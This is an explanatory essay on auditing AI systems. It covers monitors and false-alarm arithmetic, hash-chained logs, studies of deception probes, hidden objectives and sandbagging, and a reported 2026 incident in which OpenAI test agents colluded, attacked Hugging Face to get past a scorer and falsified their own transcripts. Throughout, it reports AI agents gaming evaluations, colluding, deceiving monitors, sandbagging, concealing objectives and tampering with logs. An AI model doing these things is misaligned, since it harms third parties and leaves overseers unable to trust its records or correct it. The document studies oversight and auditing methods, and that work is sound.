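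The extra computing raises the same problem as early audit modules, which drew complaints that they slowed the system down. In January 2026, Anthropic described a design that needs less computing, in which a probe on the model's activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This version refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. Google researchers reported the same month that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. They redesigned the probes, and Google used the findings when it deployed probes in its Gemini models.

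Monitors that read a model's reasoning can catch behaviour that is hard to see in its actions. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers tested this on a model that had learned to cheat in programming tasks. A monitor with access to the model's reasoning and actions caught 95 per cent of cases of two common kinds of cheating, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor with access only to the actions.

A model's written reasoning can also omit things that affected its answer. In a study published in 2025, Anthropic gave models test questions that contained hints to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average. An EDP snapshot copied the values that the program had used, whereas written reasoning is text that the model produces.

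The developers measured all these rates on their own systems. Even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them involve serious misuse. A monitor catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the harmless conversations, or about 5,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real. Either somebody has to review the flagged conversations, or the developer has to accept blocking about 5,000 harmless ones a day.

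An external auditor who sees only the flagged conversations can count the false alarms but not the missed cases. The wholesaler's module avoided this problem by also copying one in 500 ordinary orders at random. An AI auditor could also ask for a random sample of unflagged conversations, but serious misuse may be too rare for this to help. If the auditor reads 3,000 of them and finds nothing harmful, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent. In a service of this size, that would still allow about 10,000 missed cases a day, even though the true number is 10.

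The auditor can learn more by sending known examples of misuse through the live service, as with an integrated test facility, and counting how many trigger alarms. This requires both a way to submit the tests and access to the monitor's records.

### When the system can reach its own records

In the 1970s, a payroll program changed entries in its audit file only if somebody had written an instruction to do so. The people who might tamper with the file were programmers, operators and administrators, and the company could separate their duties. An AI agent that can run commands and edit files may have some of the same powers as a systems programmer. If the agent can write to the folder that holds its log, it could delete or change entries, perhaps by accident while tidying up files.

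The AICPA task force's rule that people should not have access to the log of their own actions must therefore also apply to the system. One way to do this is to have a separate computer record each command before passing it on, and to deny the agent permission to use that computer. CPAS auditors worked on copies held outside the billing system, which was a similar separation made for a different reason.

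This protects the records from the agent but not from the developer's administrators. An external auditor can detect later changes by the administrators with a chain of hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. The computer calculates each log entry's code from that entry and the previous code, so changing an old entry changes its code and every later one. The developer sends the auditor the latest code every evening, and the auditor can hold these codes without reading private conversations. If the auditor later receives the log, they can recalculate the chain and compare it with the codes they hold to see whether anyone has altered the log.

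The chain cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start or an action that nobody recorded. To find those, the auditor needs records from another source, such as the company that received the agent's email or the bank that made its payment. The AICPA task force gave much the same advice for Ultimate Corporation.

### When the monitor is a model

An auditor could read the wholesaler's rule about orders above $10,000 and check it against the complete list of orders. A classifier has no such rule, so the auditor has to test it on examples that people have already labelled. The limits of test data therefore apply to the monitor as well as to the system it monitors. The log also has to record the classifier's version and its threshold score for raising an alarm, because a small change to either can alter what it flags.

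As with controlled reprocessing, rerunning an archived copy of the classifier can confirm which version the developer used, but not that the classifier worked well. A monitor built from the same model as the system it checks may also make the same mistakes.

However, a model can flag anomalies that nobody wrote a rule for. Vasarhelyi observed that automation had removed the supervisors who could sense when a transaction looked odd, and suggested that pattern-recognition software might one day do this instead. The fixed checks at Mair's bank had no rule against negative loan balances. A language model reading the same file might well have flagged a balance of minus $30,000, although the auditor could not have known beforehand that it would.

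## Experiments that varied how much auditors could see

A developer's own monitors can use a model's activations, which external auditors seldom receive. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how much this difference in access matters. They gave auditors different levels of access to AI systems with known faults and compared how often the auditors found the faults. The auditors were people in some experiments, and AI agents or small classifiers in others.

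### Three resources and one score

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho varied three resources together: access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, a small neural network that did the auditing. They trained the probe on examples with known answers and then scored it on new ones.

The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. The next added the raw scores or probabilities behind the output, which counts as grey-box access. Higher levels added the activations of hidden layers (the stages of calculation between a network's input and output), one at a time, starting nearest the output. Goyal, Cen and Ho ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. Another auditing method might do better with the same resources, so their scores are a lower bound on the best an auditor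 could achieve.

In two of the three tasks, the probe had to separate dishonest responses from honest ones. The researchers scored it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if three dishonest responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the dishonest response scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

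AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest replies wrongly flagged as the auditor lowers the threshold for an alarm. An AUROC of 0.98 does not mean that the probe is right 98 per cent of the time. The measure also does not reflect how common lies are.

### Fairness gaps

For the first task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers to make a yes-or-no prediction about a person from five numbers, one of which marked the person's group. The probe had to estimate the gap between the two groups' average predictions using 4 to 100 queries.

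With moderately large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. The main problem is sampling error. If half of the n queries concern each group, and the classifier approves about half of each group, the standard error of a simple estimate is

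√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n.

That is 50 percentage points with 4 queries and 10 points with 100. Activations from the same few queries do little to reduce it.

The need for computing power is less general than it looks. With 100 queries, the probe's input consisted of 5,450 numbers, so a probe with roughly 10,000 adjustable values had only two units in each layer. An auditor who subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's can do so on a pocket calculator, but still needs enough queries and honest answers to them.

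### Swapped answers

In the second task, the researchers trained 1,500 similar classifiers and imagined a developer who sometimes answered a query dishonestly, by giving the model's response to a different input. They made the swap hard to spot by choosing the nearest input that received the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

A probe that received only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" is a normal response to an application, so the probe could only have detected that a particular "yes" should have been a "no" by learning the decision rule of a classifier that was new to it.

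Access helped much more here. Averaged over all numbers of queries and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC and the last hidden layer another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first added 0.05. Goyal, Cen and Ho think the first layer may keep details of the input that later layers lose. If an application gives an income of $30,000 and the activations fit an income of $50,000, a probe can detect the mismatch. Additional queries helped little beyond around 100 per classifier.

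The experiment gave the auditor an unusual advantage, because the probe had been trained on labelled examples of cheating from about 1,050 similar classifiers. It also had the developer cheat in one particular way. A developer could instead run the auditor's real application through a second, fairer model and hand over that model's activations. Those activations would match the application, so the probe would find no mismatch.

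The score of 0.50 came from a probe that had nothing to compare the answers with, such as a private set of known cases or the answers that ordinary customers get. Black-box auditors who have such a comparison might still be able to catch altered answers.

### Lies by language models

The third task used four language models, each with 24 to 72 billion published weights. In conversations from the public dataset Liars' Bench, a user asked whether a simple statement was true. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. For example, one model replied that Bishkek was a type of Kyrgyz food.

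The table gives the average AUROC over the four models, with the largest probe.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. Deeper layers added little. A probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 at any level of access.

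The results behind the average differed widely between models. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with a hidden layer scored 0.98, compared with 0.88 for 3,000 without one. For Gemma the two scores were equal, and for Mistral the larger set scored higher, at 0.88 against 0.85. An auditor could therefore make up for the missing layer with more data on two of the four models. More varied data might have helped further, because the 3,000 transcripts for each model covered only about 300 different statements.

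The text-only score is also a poor measure of what a black-box auditor can do. The probe received the text as a compressed count of words and word fragments, without their order. It also had no access to reference sources, whereas a person could use an atlas to find out that Bishkek is a city.

Fact-checking does not work when the lie is about the model itself. The researchers tested their probes, without retraining them, on three kinds of lies like this. In the first, the model denied knowing the answer to a question after the user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it chose a different multiple-choice answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, it described itself as the opposite of what it normally claimed to be.

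With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie but only 0.67 on the new kinds. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts made the probes that used hidden layers slightly worse, on average, at detecting new kinds of lie. More access also made detection worse for the multiple-choice lies.

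A likely reason is that the models had the instruction to deceive in their context when they computed the activations. The probe never received the instruction, but it may have learned to detect traces of it in the activations rather than signs of lying in general. Even with full access to the model, an auditor who trains a probe on known lies can miss other lies, just as a test deck can miss errors that nobody expected.

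Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, tested how much a deception probe helps an auditor who can already read the conversation. They compared black-box monitors, which had only the text, with white-box monitors, which also had the probe's score for each word or word fragment. The white-box monitors did slightly better, a result the researchers called weak but encouraging.

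### A hidden objective

In those experiments the auditor knew what kind of fault to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by running an "auditing game" in which teams examined a model without knowing what was wrong with it.

The hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which developers use during training to score a chat model's answers roughly as human raters would. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents about supposed errors of this kind, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents. Finally, they trained it to conceal the objective.

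The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a fourth team with only API access did not. The successful techniques included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret.

The training data gave the three teams a large advantage. An auditor who notices chocolate in an unsuitable recipe has found one odd habit, but the training documents about reward models connect that habit to others that look unrelated and explain them all. The API team could have collected any number of odd answers without finding this common cause, which the model had learned not to reveal. At Equity Funding, too, the useful evidence came from records rather than the program.

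The game cannot show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because each team had both or neither. Only one team had API access alone, so its failure may partly be due to lack of skill or bad luck. A fairer comparison would include several teams with only the weights and several with an API and the training data.

Later work shows that auditors do not always need the training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public copy of the model. For *Split Personality Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama version of it to produce a second, honest "persona" that reviews the main model's answers. The persona identified the specific invented error the model was exploiting. This method needs the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune, but not the original training data. However, these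 researchers knew what the model was hiding, unlike the teams in the game.

### When black-box tools did better

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore used AI agents as auditors, as in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an agent to compare tools on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess it. The agent examined each model 16 times with each tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

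| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with a helper | black-box | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | white-box | 22.3% |

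The other white-box tools were more useful than the honesty adjustment, but none matched the best black-box tools overall. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but on models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

The black-box tools succeeded partly because of how the researchers had planted the behaviours. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, so a prompt to continue a document could elicit the description. On the easiest of these models, continuing raw text with a helper succeeded in 86.6 per cent of attempts. The other half had learned from example conversations. When those models had also received the stronger training against confession, no black-box or white-box tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1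 percentage points.

The comparison was also uneven. The helper model used with the three black-box tools wrote many varied prompts and could follow the agent's hints, while three of the white-box tools used activations from the same 50 general prompts every time. Without a helper, the same black-box tools succeeded about as often as chat alone. One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. General prompts are unlikely to elicit this, and none of the white-box tools helped to find it. With a helper and the user-message tool, the agent found it in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

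Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box methods worked best. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. The most effective method in every setting was to begin the model's answer with words such as "My secret is" and let the model continue. Tools that read the model's activations also helped consistently, but less than this method.

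Both results rely on a broad definition of "black-box". The methods use only text input and output, but they involve writing the start of the model's answer or asking it to write the user's next message, which customers of a chat service normally cannot do. An external auditor may need the developer's permission to do this, so the experiments do not show that an ordinary customer account is enough.

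A model's explanations of its own behaviour can also make deeper access look unnecessary. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* with 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the rule used up to four of ten facts about a car to decide whether to buy it. Some models were also trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and some were not trained to explain it at all. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict its other decisions.

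When the explanations were truthful, black-box questioning matched or beat every white-box tool. When they were false or missing, tools based on gradients improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Three other kinds of white-box tool, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. Gradients helped because they measure which facts would change the decision. The other tools mostly detected which facts were present, which the auditor could already read in the question.

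### Models that hide their abilities

An auditor who tests for dangerous abilities has to consider "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game to study this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged (performed below their ability) on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. Cedar had learned to imitate a real, much weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The other three were harmless, but two of them had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages. A second team had to find the sandbagging models. It had the weights of all five models but no information about how the first team had trained them.

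In the first phase, the auditing team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit for use.

Most of the auditors' mistakes came from the transcripts and prompts. One harmless model was a copy of the weak model the auditors used as a trusted reference, padded to look bigger. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size and took its ordinary failures as signs of deceit. Prompts intended to bring out hidden ability also raised the scores of harmless models, sometimes by more than they raised Cedar's.

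Cedar scored high on a deception probe across many tests, but the auditors did not trust the probe enough to act on the result. They had some reason for caution, since double negatives set off the probes on two of the models, one of which was harmless, and another probe failed the auditors' own checks. They had no established way to tell whether a signal from inside a model was real.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. If a model had been sandbagging, training it on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. This exposed Cedar and helped clear one harmless model. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hidden skill and withdrew its earlier, correct suspicion. It finished with two of the five right. Tests after the game showed that the method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage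 points.

Even then, a rise in the score would not have proved sandbagging, because training on one answer sometimes improved harmless models too. This may not matter to an auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be, since its performance after training shows this whether or not it had been sandbagging.

Unlike the successful teams in the hidden-objective game, the auditors in this game had the weights but not the training data, and they mostly failed. The two games differ in too many other ways to attribute the failures to the missing data alone. For example, the team that prepared the sandbagging models designed them to defeat the auditors.

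### Planted and natural faults

The sandbagging game was unusual in including harmless models. Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, so an agent that suspected every model would always be right. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also included harmless models in its test of Anthropic's own audit methods. A person working with an AI agent caught three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of two harmless ones. However, this was an easier test because the sabotaging models had not been trained in concealment.

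Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a fault that develops gradually in ordinary training may be more diffuse. But planted faults can also be harder to find, because researchers often train their models to resist particular auditing methods. A model with an accidental fault would not have had this training, although it might recognise that it was being tested.

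Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided the problem by studying odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. It had been misled by the names of two inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

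The researchers then gave an AI agent the original conversations and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations that had helped in earlier auditing games did not improve the predictions. This held for two target models and for agents based on models from three companies. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The researchers did not let the agent run the changed prompt because that would have revealed the answer, but a real auditor with black-box access could run it.

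The main finding of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) is that the way researchers plant a fault can also change which tools seem to work. A "model organism" is a model deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the training had also damaged other abilities, including general conversation. They planted the same rules again by a gentler method. One white-box tool, which translates activations from the middle of a network into words, tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain the tool's earlier failures.

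Some planted faults may be very weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench* showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven met both conditions, so an auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been partly right.

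The models in these experiments were also smaller than the systems that most concern regulators. The classifiers in the fairness and swapped-answer tasks took five numbers as input, and the language models in the lie-detection task had at most 72 billion weights. Results from the small classifiers are most useful where the reason behind them does not depend on size. For example, an auditor can estimate a model's average output from its outputs, whatever the model's size. Findings about which hidden layer helps most may not hold for larger models, since the best layer already varied among the four language models.

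### Poor tools and useful access

If an auditor finds a fault with white-box access, the access was sufficient. A failure is harder to interpret, because someone with a better tool or more skill might have found the fault in the same weights. In one group of *AuditBench* models, the hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. Sparse autoencoders gave the auditing agent a strong clue, showing features connected with programming problems and their expected inputs and outputs, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the behaviour.

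The tools are also still changing. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) modified a method that turns activations into written descriptions, one of the three that had failed to help Karvonen's agent. They let it combine information from several layers and text positions, and reduced the number of false claims in its descriptions. The changes improved its results on auditing tasks, although longer training sometimes made those results worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes making such tools clearly useful to auditing agents as an open challenge.

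Fine-tuning has a better record so far. It exposed Cedar after transcripts and prompts had failed, and the limited-parameter method worked on all seven of the *AuditBench* models that passed the screening. A developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface without handing over the weights, and auditors don't need to know how to interpret activations to use it.

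## Outside investigators on the developer's premises in 2026

When something goes wrong at an AI company, the company usually decides what investigators may see, whereas the researchers decide this in an auditing game. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages and began looking together for ways to cheat. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. OpenAI then let three outsiders work in its offices and examine the records.

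Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined them as a contractor, was chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of their work in detail, along with their findings.

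### Seven questions and six days

The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July for two days on site. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, bringing the total to six days. METR took no fee, under its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators could try to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
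- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the benchmark itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and what the company planned to do about them.

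OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. According to the company, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine this earlier or later activity. Financial auditors also work on a fixed period, but a company's financial year is set before anyone knows where problems will occur, whereas OpenAI chose these dates after the event. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents later used for their messages, and 13 July because it was the day of the final serious attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could not check the first claim, but the second agreed with the transcripts and with Hugging Face's own account of when it had cut the agents off.

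### Records instead of the model

OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw written reasoning. It also supplied a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions. The investigators could not search the company's systems themselves but could ask for more data.

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind the other 5 per cent, including a version without the filters that block hacking requests.

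The investigators had less than black-box access to the main model, yet they learned things that no amount of black-box testing would have revealed. Hugging Face could see from its logs that somebody was breaking in, and OpenAI could see from the benchmark scores which tasks the agents had passed, but neither company could explain the attack from this information. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents given these impossible tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the correct answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how to get past this check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

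The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. Some ran experiments to gather information for the group, though doing so would probably ruin their own chances of passing. Written reasoning can omit what influenced a model, as Anthropic's experiment with hints showed, but here the investigators could also trace messages to the agents that had written and read them.

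Without access to the main model, the investigators could not rerun the events with one thing changed. Such an experiment might have shown whether the same agents would have behaved well if every task had been solvable, or if the instructions had been firmer. The records suggest that impossible tasks led the agents to cheat, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment would have been.

### What the return visits added

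For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. Such a search can easily miss agents that planned, advised or recruited others without taking part in those steps.

The investigators questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data, and returned on 5 and 6 August to clarify this and run more experiments. Their second draft still listed gaps in the data. OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the company used a much simpler rule, selecting any agent in the test whose transcript mentioned the main message board.

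Wijk and colleagues checked the new set by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small pieces missing, they estimated that the set covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

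Grosman's team had compared Equity Funding's loan file with its books in much the same way. Comparing two records can reveal an item missing from one of them, but not one missing from both, and in the 2026 investigation both records came from OpenAI. The agents had also communicated in places that the copied board did not cover, although scans of the transcripts suggested that this was a small share of their communication.

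The extra data corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and the investigators had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. If they had published after the two days originally planned, they would have misunderstood the role of one of the main organisers.

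OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data, though it also had a reason to, since the published report would otherwise have said the evidence was incomplete. An investigator who is allowed to report gaps in the evidence has some influence over whether the company fills them.

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, agents had falsified the record of their actions, so that it showed one command when they had run another. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and in the cases the investigators saw, none mentioned deceiving people. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. But the AI classifier that searched for them missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

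A successful forgery might have left no trace, but Wijk and colleagues thought one unlikely because they would have expected to find some attempts of middling skill as well as the crude tests, and they found none. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same classifiers that had missed some of the crude tests. At least a fifth of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and a looser count put the share at around half.

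The copy of the message board had a different weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held the board. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. A chain of hashes could have exposed later changes to the board, but exposing the falsified commands would have required a log that the agents could not access.

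As for the company itself, OpenAI formally stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

### Analysis by unreliable assistants

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was only one million, the whole set came to about a billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read it. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents of their own. At the investigators' request, OpenAI raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

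The assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When asked to review the case, a second assistant said the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

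GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators were using it to read the evidence about all the participants, including itself. They found no case of it lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught a lie. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its models' raw reasoning.

This weakens the report's details more than its main findings. An anecdote about one agent's motives may rest on a summary that nobody fully checked. The finding that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together is much better supported, because it rests on many messages and transcripts, and Hugging Face's own records also showed the intrusion.

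### Redactions and goodwill

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the investigators replaced some of the others with labeled paraphrases. The company also cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

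The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can therefore see roughly where information is missing, but they have to trust the investigators about how much it matters.

OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators revised it in response. In a footnote, they acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive claims. This admission is probably more important than the redactions, because readers can't see where an author softened a word or gave a finding less prominence. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to make such concessions.

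METR nevertheless considered the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI had brought outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, made busy staff available and supplied more data when asked. This was a large advance on the black-box access that evaluators usually had at the start of the year. It is a weaker precedent for independence, because OpenAI chose the investigators and set the dates and limits of their inquiry.

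METR had taken a broader approach a few months earlier in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covered internal models at four developers. Wijk and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents on hard tasks often break rules and act deceptively, and that their judgement is much worse than a human expert's. A review of several companies can help show whether a behaviour is widespread, a question the OpenAI agreement excluded, but it cannot easily follow 1,200 agents through a single week. The two kinds of work resemble a regular audit and a fraud investigation, and neither replaces the other.

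### Evaluators who stay

An investigator who arrives after an incident can explain it but not prevent it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should work inside AI companies throughout development, with the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that outsiders have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened during internal testing and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

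Apollo has an interest here, since it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but on this incident the argument is hard to fault. It is less certain that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The evaluator might have heard about this and raised the alarm, if somebody had noticed it by then and thought it worth mentioning.

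In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for the companies. The companies still chose whom to admit. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, while promising "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI.

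Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's staff would test models and their safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

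Accenture's independence is open to question. Anthropic pays for the work, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies were also already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group built around its Claude models, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A damaging finding about Claude would therefore hurt a service that Accenture sells. Anthropic later listed independence among the things evaluators need, and said that they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

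That list appeared in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it could not publish some safety-relevant material because it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could see this material and give the public their conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. A week later, Aswad (2026) still questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

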